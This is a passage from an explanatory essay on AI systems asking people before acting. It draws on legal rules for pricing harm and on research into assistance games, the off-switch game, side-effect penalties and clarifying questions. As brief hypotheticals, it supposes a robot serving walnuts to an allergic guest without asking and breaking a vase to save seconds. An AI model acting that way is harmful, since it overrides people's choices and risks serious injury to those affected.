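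The more questions people are asked, the greater the burden of answering them. A landlord whose repair system sends him 50 requests a day may start approving everything without reading it. His answers then protect him no better than the polite guest's answers protect her. It might have been better for the system to request approval only for the few decisions that could go badly wrong.

### How the law sets a price

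Courts have a similar problem when someone damages or takes another person's property. They know that the owner has lost something, but not how much it mattered to her. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed contrast two ways of dealing with this. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants what she owns has to buy it at a price she accepts. Under a *liability rule*, others can take or damage it without her consent if they pay what a court decides it is worth.

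Under a property rule, nobody else has to estimate how much a right matters to the person who holds it. If the tenant has a right to keep strangers out of her flat, the landlord can offer her money to let a plumber in while she is at work, and she can refuse any offer that is too low. But bargaining takes time, and owners may ask for more than they would accept. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town that wants to buy land for a park from a thousand owners. Each owner might hold out for a high price, and the purchase could fail even if the park was worth more to the town than the land was to all its owners together. Bargaining is also impossible before most accidents, since drivers don't know whom they will hit.

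A liability rule avoids these problems, but the court may get the amount wrong. In the English case *Ruxley Electronics v Forsyth*, a builder agreed to make Forsyth's swimming pool 7 feet 6 inches deep at its deepest point but made it only 6 feet 9 inches. The pool was still safe for diving, and the mistake hadn't reduced the value of the property. Rebuilding it to the agreed depth would have cost about 21,560 pounds. The trial judge awarded Forsyth 2,500 pounds for loss of amenity, meaning lost enjoyment. The Court of Appeal gave him the full cost of rebuilding, but in 1995 the House of Lords restored the original award.

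Everyone accepted that Forsyth had wanted a deeper pool. The market value of his loss was zero, which was too low because he cared about the depth even if buyers didn't. The cost of rebuilding, 21,560 pounds, was probably too high. The trial judge had found that he didn't intend to rebuild, and if he would rather keep the money than spend it on a deeper pool, the extra depth was worth less than that to him. These two figures limit the range, but they don't show that the depth was worth 2,500 pounds to him rather than 1,000 or 10,000. The judge had to estimate, as courts usually do under a liability rule.

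### AI systems that ask before acting

An AI system could get a person's agreement before it affects something she cares about, or it could act on its own estimate and try to make up for any mistakes. Asking first is safer when the system might be badly wrong about how much something matters to her, particularly if money couldn't make up for the harm.

Researchers have built the incentive to ask into a model called an *assistance game*. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A person and a robot both get a higher score the better things go by the person's standards, but only the person knows what those standards are. The robot therefore has a reason to observe her, ask questions and wait for permission. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same group shows when a robot should let a person decide whether to go ahead with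 an action. If *U* is how much better acting is for her than not acting, and she always chooses correctly, then

$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0)$$

The left side is the expected value of leaving the choice to her, and the right side is the expected value of the robot's best guess. For the host, *U* is how much better it is to serve the dish than to replace it, with a 95 percent chance of being 20 and a 5 percent chance of being −24,970. The left side is then 19 and the right side is 0, so leaving the choice to the guest is worth 19 points, or 18 after subtracting the 1 point lost by asking. If the robot is certain what *U* is, the two sides are equal and the robot gains nothing by asking. A robot that is wrongly certain that walnuts hardly matter would therefore serve them without asking.

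Research on side effects deals with harm that a system causes while doing something else. One approach is to penalize a system for changing anything it doesn't have to, but someone still has to decide how large the penalty should be. A robot will break a vase to save a few seconds if the penalty is too small, and do nothing useful if it is too large. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, have a system learn about side effects from people's feedback. In one example, a robot has to push a box across a room without dirtying a rug. A strict user objects to every side effect, while a lenient one objects only to severe ones, so the feedback can reflect how serious the harm is. The user also sets a limit on how much worse the robot may do its main task to avoid side effects. She has to supply this limit because the robot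 can't work it out from knowing that she likes clean rugs.

Language models have a mixed record of asking for missing information. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering* (2025), Vijayvargiya and colleagues removed details from programming tasks and let models ask a simulated user for them. The models did significantly better when they asked, but had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. *QuestBench* (2025), by Li, Kim and Wang, gave models problems with one missing fact and had them choose the question that would supply it. They were good at this in simple mathematics but much worse in logic and planning, even when they could solve the same problems when no fact was missing.

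These tests used older models, and they measure whether a model notices missing facts, not whether it recognizes which of those facts could lead to serious harm if missed. A model could do well on both tests and still ask the host about napkins but not about nut allergies before putting walnuts in the dish.

Users can partly make up for this by deciding in advance when a system has to ask. The landlord could let his repair system spend up to 50 dollars on a job without asking anyone, but require it to get the tenant's permission before it sends a stranger into her flat. The system would then make only small decisions based on its own estimate of how much things matter, and its mistakes in those would do little harm. The landlord would still have to think of the dangerous cases himself. For example, a tenant who bottle-feeds a newborn might need to be asked before the plumber turns off the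 water, even if the job costs only 20 dollars.
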